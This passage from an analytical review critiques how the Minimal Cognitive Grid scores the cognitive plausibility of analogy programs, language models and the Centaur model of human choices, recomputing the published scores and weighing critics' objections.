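2. **Error patterns (E).** Give each test +1 if the system's errors resemble people's and −1 if they do not. Average these values, add 1 and divide by 2.
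3. **Response times (T).** For each test, divide the gap between the system's time and the human time by the human time to get d. Then T is the average of 1/(1 + d).

The overall score is a weighted sum of the scores on the grid's three dimensions. Donvito and Lieto don't state the weights, but their results match a plain average of whichever dimensions have data.

The best case is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern. SME and CogSketch together scored 0.916, and the median person in the best age group scored 0.733, a difference of 0.183. The accuracy score is therefore A = 1/(1 + 0.183) = 0.845. The four problems that the programs missed are among the six hardest for people, so the error score is E = 1. There is no timing score, so the combined score is the average of A and E, which is 0.923.

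SME and CogSketch lose points here for outperforming the people they are compared with. This makes sense if the aim is to explain human reasoning, because a model that never makes people's mistakes can't explain them. But the penalty depends on the comparison group. The programs score about as well as people at the 95th percentile, so A would be close to 1 if they were compared with that group.

By the same rule, GPT-6 Astra would lose points for being more efficient than a typical person. ARC Prize reports that it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3.

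Under the accuracy formula, A cannot fall below 0.5, even for a system that gets every question wrong where people get every question right, because the largest possible difference is 1. The formula also lets opposite errors cancel, so a system that scores 20 points above people on one test and 20 points below on another gets a perfect 1.

The timing formula penalizes slowness more than speed. People took 9.6 seconds on average over a set of geometric analogies. A program that answered instantly would get 0.5, while one that took 96 seconds would get 0.1. A robot that needs 30 minutes for a job a person does in one minute would get 0.03.

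Donvito and Lieto entered no timing scores, citing a complete lack of data, but they describe some evidence. On the same geometric analogies, SME and CogSketch chose people's preferred answer to all 20 problems, and the programs' processing demands had a correlation of 0.59 with human response times. A correlation indicates whether the same problems are slow for both, which is arguably more informative than raw speed. Their rules allow an estimate of this kind as a timing score. Adding this test would lower the programs' performance match from 0.923 to about 0.83.

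### What happens when error data are missing

When nobody has studied a system's errors on some test, Donvito and Lieto leave the error part out, so as not to inflate or deflate the result. The effect is large all the same:

| System and test | Human score | System's score | Error pattern | Performance match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one-sentence stories | 0.960 | 0.891 | −1 | 0.468 |
| Flan-T5, story analogies | 0.857 | 0.450 | no data | 0.711 |
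| Llama, Raven's matrices | 0.733 | 0.880 | −1 | 0.436 |
| MET-CL, ratings of metaphors | 1.000 | 0.599 | no data | 0.714 |

GPT-4o came within 7 points of human performance and Flan-T5 fell 41 points short, but Flan-T5 gets the higher score because nobody examined its mistakes. Without error data, even a system that answered everything wrong would score at least 0.5, more than GPT-4o. It would be fairer to report a range, which for Flan-T5 would be 0.355 to 0.855, depending on its unknown errors.

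Some of the −1 scores are also questionable. For Llama, Donvito and Lieto cite Zhang and Wang's finding that accuracy declined as the matrices became more complex, and they describe the decline as similar to that seen in people and SME. Yet they score it −1. With +1, Llama would get 0.936 on this test, slightly above SME.

The story test, AnaloBench, has a different problem. Donvito and Lieto infer unhuman errors from a drop in accuracy on longer stories, which they say was much more pronounced for language models. Between one-sentence and 30-sentence stories, people's accuracy fell by 22.7 points and the model's by 28.4. That is a difference, but a thin basis for a verdict on error patterns, and treating the pattern as unknown would double the model's score on each of the three story lengths. (The model is GPT-4 in the text and GPT-4o in the table. Similarly, the table lists GPT-3's result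 on letter-string puzzles under GPT-3.5.)

The evidence is much better for the letter-string puzzles, in which the solver continues a pattern such as "abcd becomes abce". Lewis and Mitchell sorted the wrong answers by type. People's most common mistake was to apply a plausible rule other than the intended one. This accounted for 39% of their errors, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. Both models fail to match people on a plus-or-minus scale, although GPT-4 came much closer.

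Researchers could learn more from such tests by changing the problems systematically. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes a comparison of people and models on digit matrices, a text version of Raven's test, that tracks accuracy, response times and errors as the problems become more complex. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review, reports that moving the blank in these matrices from the bottom right corner to another position made little difference to people, but the GPT models struggled with it. A single score for "language models" is also a poor summary, because the review reports that Claude 3 reached human level on one test of analogies between word meanings while GPT-4 and Llama-405B did not.

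MET-CL's result depends on an assumed human score. Seventy judges rated how well its output captured the meaning of 630 metaphors, and the average was 5.99 out of 10. No judges rated human answers, so Donvito and Lieto set the human score at a perfect 10. If people's answers had averaged 7, the accuracy part of MET-CL's result would be 0.91 instead of 0.71.

They treat ChatGPT's generation of story analogies the same way. Judges gave it 82.7%. With no error data, it gets 0.853, the highest score of any language model, although the only evidence on this creative task is that people liked the output.

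Matteo Da Pelo's 2025 article *Artificial creativity*, which Donvito and Lieto cite as a use of the grid, defines artificial creativity as a generative mechanism without cognition, intention or authenticity. In the grid's terms, a purely functional system could produce original work, but the work alone would not show that the system creates as people do. Da Pelo's definition fits ChatGPT more easily than MET-CL, which follows a psychological theory of metaphor. The definition excludes cognition altogether, whereas the grid would place the two systems at different points on a scale.

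### Adding up the score

The plausibility score combines the three dimensions:

plausibility = 0.5 × structure + 0.25 × generality + 0.25 × performance match

| System | Structure | Generality | Performance match | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogSketch | 0.606 | 0.125 | 0.923 | 0.565 |
| SME | 0.606 | 0.063 | 0.923 | 0.549 |
| MET-CL | 0.407 | 0.125 | 0.714 | 0.413 |
| Language models | 0.109 | 0.500 | 0.578 | 0.324 |

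The language models' score of 0.578 is the average of nine separate results. Donvito and Lieto's written formula, which averages the accuracy differences and the error scores before combining them, gives 0.419 instead. Using this figure would lower the models' total to 0.284.

Donvito and Lieto also publish totals in which the three dimensions count equally. MET-CL still leads the language models, 0.415 to 0.396, if sensory and motor ability keeps its half weight within generality. If the five domains also count equally, the language models lead, 0.496 to 0.440. Donvito and Lieto call this paradoxical, since nobody designed language models around a theory of cognition, and take it as a sign that equal weights suit the grid's purpose less well. In their conclusion, they say the results validate the framework because the language models scored as expected.

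Together, those two steps are circular. A welcome ranking can't support the framework if an unwelcome one would have counted against the weights. Donvito and Lieto do have an independent reason for their weights. They want the score to indicate whether a system can serve as a testbed for theories of the mind, and that depends most on its mechanisms. This is a good reason to give structure more weight, but it makes the language models' low rank largely a consequence of what the score is for. Validating the score would require outside evidence, for example that high-scoring systems have led psychologists to more successful predictions.

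They also reply that the ranking is robust, because this reversal is the only change that equal weights produce. That is true of the weights they tried. If generality and performance match share the remaining weight equally, language models rank above MET-CL once the weight of structure falls below 0.29, or below 0.44 with five equal domains.

The order of the bottom two is more sensitive to the scores than to the weights:

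| Change to the published scores | MET-CL | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.413 | 0.324 |
| MET-CL's unknown errors scored −1 | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| Llama's errors on Raven's matrices scored +1 | 0.413 | 0.338 |
| Language models get half credit for sensory and motor ability | 0.413 | 0.387 |
| Language models get full credit for it | 0.413 | 0.449 |

MET-CL's lead therefore disappears if its errors turn out to differ from people's, and language models would overtake it if they became fully competent with robots. The last two rows combine new abilities with old test results, so they illustrate the formula and are not scores for any 2026 model. SME and CogSketch rank highest in every case, though their performance match comes from a single test.

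Even with half the weight on structure, a system with a structural score of 0 but perfect generality and performance match would get an overall score of 0.505, well above MET-CL's.

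## Applying the grid to Centaur, a model trained to predict human choices

Centaur is a language model that a large team of cognitive scientists trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). Da Pelo and colleagues scored it on the grid because they thought its close match to human behaviour could lead people into the ascription fallacy. They call their combination of grid scores and companion experiments LAPITHS, after the people who fought the centaurs in Greek myth.

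To build the model, Binz and colleagues assembled Psych-101, a dataset of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw on each trial, which button they pressed and what happened next. Then they took Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on these transcripts. They left its original parameters unchanged and trained new ones, equal in number to 0.15% of the originals. The training penalised errors only on the text that recorded a human response, so the model learned to predict choices rather than complete instructions.

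Centaur's success is measured by negative log-likelihood. Before each choice, the model gives every option a probability. If it gave probability p to the option the person then took, the score for that choice is −ln p, and the final score is the average over all choices. Lower scores are better. Perfect prediction gives 0, and guessing evenly between two options gives −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693.

On participants left out of its training data, Centaur averaged 0.44, where lower scores are better. Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58, and cognitive models, each designed for a particular type of task, averaged 0.56. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

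Binz and colleagues' claims on this basis have changed over time. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) write in *Not Even Wrong* that the 2024 preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the published version is milder. In *Nature*, Binz and colleagues call Centaur a "foundation model of human cognition" and an important step towards a unified theory. They say the next step should be to translate the model into such a theory. Da Pelo and colleagues write that Centaur's makers consider it a candidate for a unified theory, which fits the preprint better than the article.

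### The two-step task

Da Pelo and colleagues scored Centaur on only one task, the two-step task. They chose it because Binz and colleagues had used it both to show that Centaur can handle new situations and to compare the model's internal activity with the brain's.

In the usual version, the participant picks one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30%. On arrival, the participant picks one of two aliens, who gives either treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly, so the participant has to keep learning.

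Suppose that rocket A usually goes to the red planet. The participant takes A, lands on the blue planet for once, and gets treasure there. A model-free learner credits the rocket. If A's value was 0.5 and the learner moves its estimates a fifth of the way towards each new result, the value becomes

0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

and the learner is more likely to take A again. A model-based learner uses what it knows about the routes. The treasure has made the blue planet more attractive, and rocket B is the better way to get there. If the blue planet is now worth 0.6 and the red one 0.4, the rockets are worth

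A: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46

B: 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54

so this learner switches to B. Some people learn in one way, some in the other, and some mix the two. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play the game by itself, feeding its own choices back to it, its simulated players varied in the same way.

Psych-101 contains the task with rockets but not a version with magic carpets that other researchers had used. On the magic-carpet data, where lower scores are better, Centaur scored 0.51, Llama 0.63, and a standard cognitive model that combines both kinds of learning 0.61. Binz and colleagues had fitted the cognitive model to a rocket experiment. When it is fitted to other participants in the magic-carpet study instead, it scores 0.588, so Centaur keeps most of its lead.

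### Centaur's scores

From theories of how people learn in this task, Da Pelo and colleagues derive four constraints.

| Constraint | Weight | Score | Their reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning step by step from each reward | 1/3 | 0 | Centaur's parameters are fixed during the task |
| Valuing first choices by where they lead | 1/3 | 0 | It has no explicit representation of the transition probabilities |
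| Keeping information until the reward arrives | 1/6 | 1 | It can look back over the whole session in its prompt |
| Limited memory capacity | 1/6 | 0 | People hold three or four items, while Centaur has no such limit |

Centaur's structural score is 0.17, and its functional/structural ratio is 4.72. Its generality score is 0.37 because it gets full credit for quantitative knowledge, fluid reasoning and language but none for vision or for sensory and motor ability. Its performance match score is 0.96. Structure carries half the weight in the plausibility score, which is 0.42 and stays between 0.32 and 0.51 when Da Pelo and colleagues raise or lower the weights by 30%.

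That total is slightly higher than the 0.413 that Donvito and Lieto gave MET-CL, a program designed around a psychological theory of metaphor. The two scores are based on different tasks and constraints, but a common scale is not much use if it doesn't allow comparisons like this one.

The accuracy part of performance match doesn't work here. No choice in the two-step task is simply correct, so there is no human accuracy to compare with. As a stand-in, Da Pelo and colleagues use the fitted cognitive model's 0.58 and score Centaur by its distance from that figure. Centaur therefore loses points for predicting people better than the baseline model does. Applying the same formula to other predictors gives odd results:

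| Predictor | Negative log-likelihood | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive model used as the baseline | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Llama without extra training | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Centaur | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Random guessing | 0.693 | 0.90 |
| Perfect prediction | 0 | 0.63 |

Fixing this would barely change the total, which would reach only 0.43 even with full marks for accuracy. The error score of 1 is better supported because it is based on the mixture of learning styles in Centaur's simulated players.

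Da Pelo and colleagues do not give Centaur a score for timing. Binz and colleagues had found that people responded more slowly where Centaur was less certain, and that Centaur's uncertainty accounted for more of the variation in response times than the cognitive models' uncertainty did (87% against 77%). Da Pelo and colleagues seem right to reply that this uncertainty comes from the same probabilities that Centaur learned from human choices, so it is not separate evidence of how long any process takes.

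The structural scores are harder to defend. Da Pelo and colleagues deny Centaur the first constraint because its parameters don't change during the task. But the standard cognitive model also keeps its five fitted parameters fixed during the task and updates its value estimates instead. Centaur could hold something similar to those estimates in its internal activity, since it receives the results of all earlier trials. For the second constraint, they point out that Centaur produces each prediction in a single pass through the network, but that pass goes through many layers and could include a calculation like the one for rockets A and B. They did not look inside the model to check. They give credit for the third constraint even though, as they acknowledge, looking back over a text is very different from human working memory.

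Under the strictest reading, Centaur meets no constraint and its total falls to 0.34. If it turned out to meet the first three, the total would be 0.75. The published range of 0.32 to 0.51 comes only from changing the weights.

Da Pelo and colleagues also don't score any rival model, which makes Centaur's 0.42 hard to interpret. The obvious candidate is the standard cognitive model, which by design updates values after each reward, uses the transition probabilities and keeps track of the first choice, but has no capacity limit. With half credit for fluid reasoning, none for the other domains and full credit for performance match, it would score about 0.68. This supports their low ranking of Centaur, but the constraints come from the theory that the cognitive model implements, so that model was almost bound to score well.

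### Ordinary language models with the rewards in view

The grid scores don't show whether other models could predict human choices as well as Centaur does. Da Pelo and colleagues tried to match Centaur's predictions with five general language models that had no training on Psych-101. They used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a file for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. The file described the rewards in the task.

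They took 300 human decisions and asked each model to make each decision 150 times. They used the share of answers that matched the person's choice as the model's probability for that choice. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.54, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 0.55, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.56 and DeepSeek R1 0.58, where lower is better. All five did better than the standard cognitive model's published 0.61 but worse than Centaur's 0.51. The gap between Maverick and Centaur was not statistically significant (p = 0.095), but a test on 300 decisions can easily miss a real difference. The comparison is also rough, because Binz and colleagues computed Centaur's figure directly from its probabilities.

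The bigger problem is that, in the example Da Pelo and colleagues print, an entry in the file states which planet each rocket will reach on that trial and which aliens will give treasure. They instruct the models to consider only this file when choosing. The human players found out what an alien would give only after they had picked it.

A control run by Da Pelo and colleagues shows that nearly all of the fit had come from information that the people lacked. When they removed the current trial's reward information, Maverick's score rose to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, close to the 0.693 of random guessing.

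The control contradicts the claim that ordinary models can do what Centaur does. Without the answers, the two retested models predict people less well than both the standard cognitive model and the original Llama (0.63). *Minimal Cognitive Grid: New Results and Applications*, Lieto's own summary of the work, overstates the result by describing these systems' performance as equivalent to Centaur's. The results do support a weaker claim, that a good score doesn't identify the mechanism behind it, because a system can score 0.54 by a method that no human player could have used.

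### The comparison with brain activity

Binz and colleagues also tested whether training on choices had made Centaur's internal activity more like the brain's. They used brain scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a linear model on two blocks of trials to predict the region's activity from Centaur's internal activity before each choice and after each result, then tested it on a third block. Centaur's internal activity gave better predictions than Llama's at every layer they compared, with a correlation that peaked at about 0.37. On scans of people reading sentences, the gain from the extra training was tiny and statistically significant only when they pooled the layers.

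Orr and colleagues think the two-step result reflects the task. Any system that predicts choices well has to track information such as recent rewards, and so does the brain. A linear model could detect that shared information even if the system and the brain processed it in different ways.

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that high correlations are easy to get. They asked three of their language models to state, along with each choice, how active 14 brain regions would be. The stated values correlated with the human ones at 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.92 for Maverick and 0.86 for GPT-5.1. But the instructions included an example activation profile for each of the task's two steps. In both examples, visual regions are highly active and deeper structures such as the thalamus are not, and the two profiles correlate at 0.89. A model could probably have come close to the reported correlations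 by repeating an example.

The two studies also measured different things. Da Pelo and colleagues correlated values across regions within one decision, so a model that repeats the same profile every time does well. Binz and colleagues correlated values across trials within one region, where such a model would have no predictive power. Da Pelo and colleagues concede that their figures aren't comparable with Centaur's and may partly reflect the example they used. Their experiment therefore does little to weaken the brain result, and Orr and colleagues' objection is more serious.

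### Does prediction help explain the mind?

Orr and colleagues, one of whom (Christian Lebiere) helped write the Newell test, credit Binz and colleagues with an impressive dataset and an easy method for modelling new experiments. But they object that Centaur is on its way to being a unified model of behaviour without cognition. A theory such as ACT-R rules out some behaviour. For instance, it could not produce memories that grow easier to recall as time passes. Centaur could learn that pattern as readily as real forgetting if someone put it in the training data. If Centaur's predictions failed, researchers would not know whether to blame the data, the training method or the network, and the failure would not count against any hypothesis about the mind. Orr and colleagues call Centaur "not even wrong" for these reasons.

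They also dispute Binz and colleagues' claim that Centaur meets most of the Newell test's criteria. In their assessment, it clearly or probably meets three of the twelve: it uses a great deal of knowledge, copes with the unexpected and uses language. They point out that the people in the experiments often saw pictures or timed signals, while Centaur gets a written description. Nobody has tested whether people behave the same way when given the written version.

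The best answer to Orr and colleagues is a case study in the *Nature* article. In an earlier experiment, participants had chosen between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated as good or bad. Binz and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to generate an explanation of the choices, which was that people pick the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. As a formal model, this strategy fitted the data better than the original study's three models but much worse than Centaur (181.7 against 72.5, where lower is better). Binz and colleagues then looked at the ten choices where Centaur had the largest advantage and found that people had gone against the majority to follow a more reliable expert. They replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two rules, which brought the score to 71.7, level with Centaur, in a model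 simple enough to understand.

In this example, the researchers used Centaur to learn which choices were predictable, then found the explanation themselves. Centaur therefore contributed to the science of the mind despite its poor structural score, and the grid has no place to record that contribution. But the contribution doesn't make Centaur a model of human mechanisms, and Orr and colleagues' view on that narrower question is consistent with the grid's assessment.

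Other critics doubt that Centaur behaves like a person outside the conditions of its training. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) report that simple changes to an experiment can make its behaviour wildly implausible. The critics' examples reported in *Science* include recall of far too many digits and superhuman reaction times. The digit recall supports the score of 0 that Da Pelo and colleagues gave Centaur for limited memory. Binz and colleagues propose using Centaur in place of human participants when researchers try out experiments, but Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that it is not yet ready for this.

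In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) suspect that the model bypasses the tasks. Liu and Ding (2025) tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, using the four tasks where Centaur does best. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four when the instructions were deleted, and also when they said always to answer J. When only the sequence of past button presses remained, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

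The button-press result is good evidence that habits such as repeating or alternating account for part of Centaur's success. The test with the letter J is weaker because Centaur is meant to predict the person in the transcript. That person plainly wasn't always pressing J, so a good predictor should have ignored the instruction to do so. Centaur also did worse in every altered condition than with the original text, so it does use the context. Liu and Ding accept that the general approach may still be valid.

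Binz and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to their critics. They had not answered questions about Liu and Ding's findings when Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* went to press. Nobody appears to have published a response to the LAPITHS paper yet.

Da Pelo and colleagues cite Palminteri and Wu's *Beyond computational equivalence* (2026) among works that discuss the risk of confusing behaviour with cognition. The paper is about consciousness in machines and mentions Centaur only in passing, and its main argument goes against the grid's approach. Palminteri and Wu argue that researchers should not require proof that a machine runs the same computations as a person, because the computations in both brains and language models are too opaque to observe directly. Scientists inferred the hidden processes of the human mind from behaviour, and Palminteri and Wu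 think they may do the same for machines.

By Palminteri and Wu's standard, behaviour is good evidence for a process only if the behaviour would be unlikely without that process. Training a system to show some behaviour makes that behaviour likely whatever goes on inside the system, so the behaviour loses most of its value as evidence. This applies to Centaur's match to human choices, because its developers trained it on human choices. Tests designed to separate one process from another, in situations that the training data did not cover, would provide more informative evidence.
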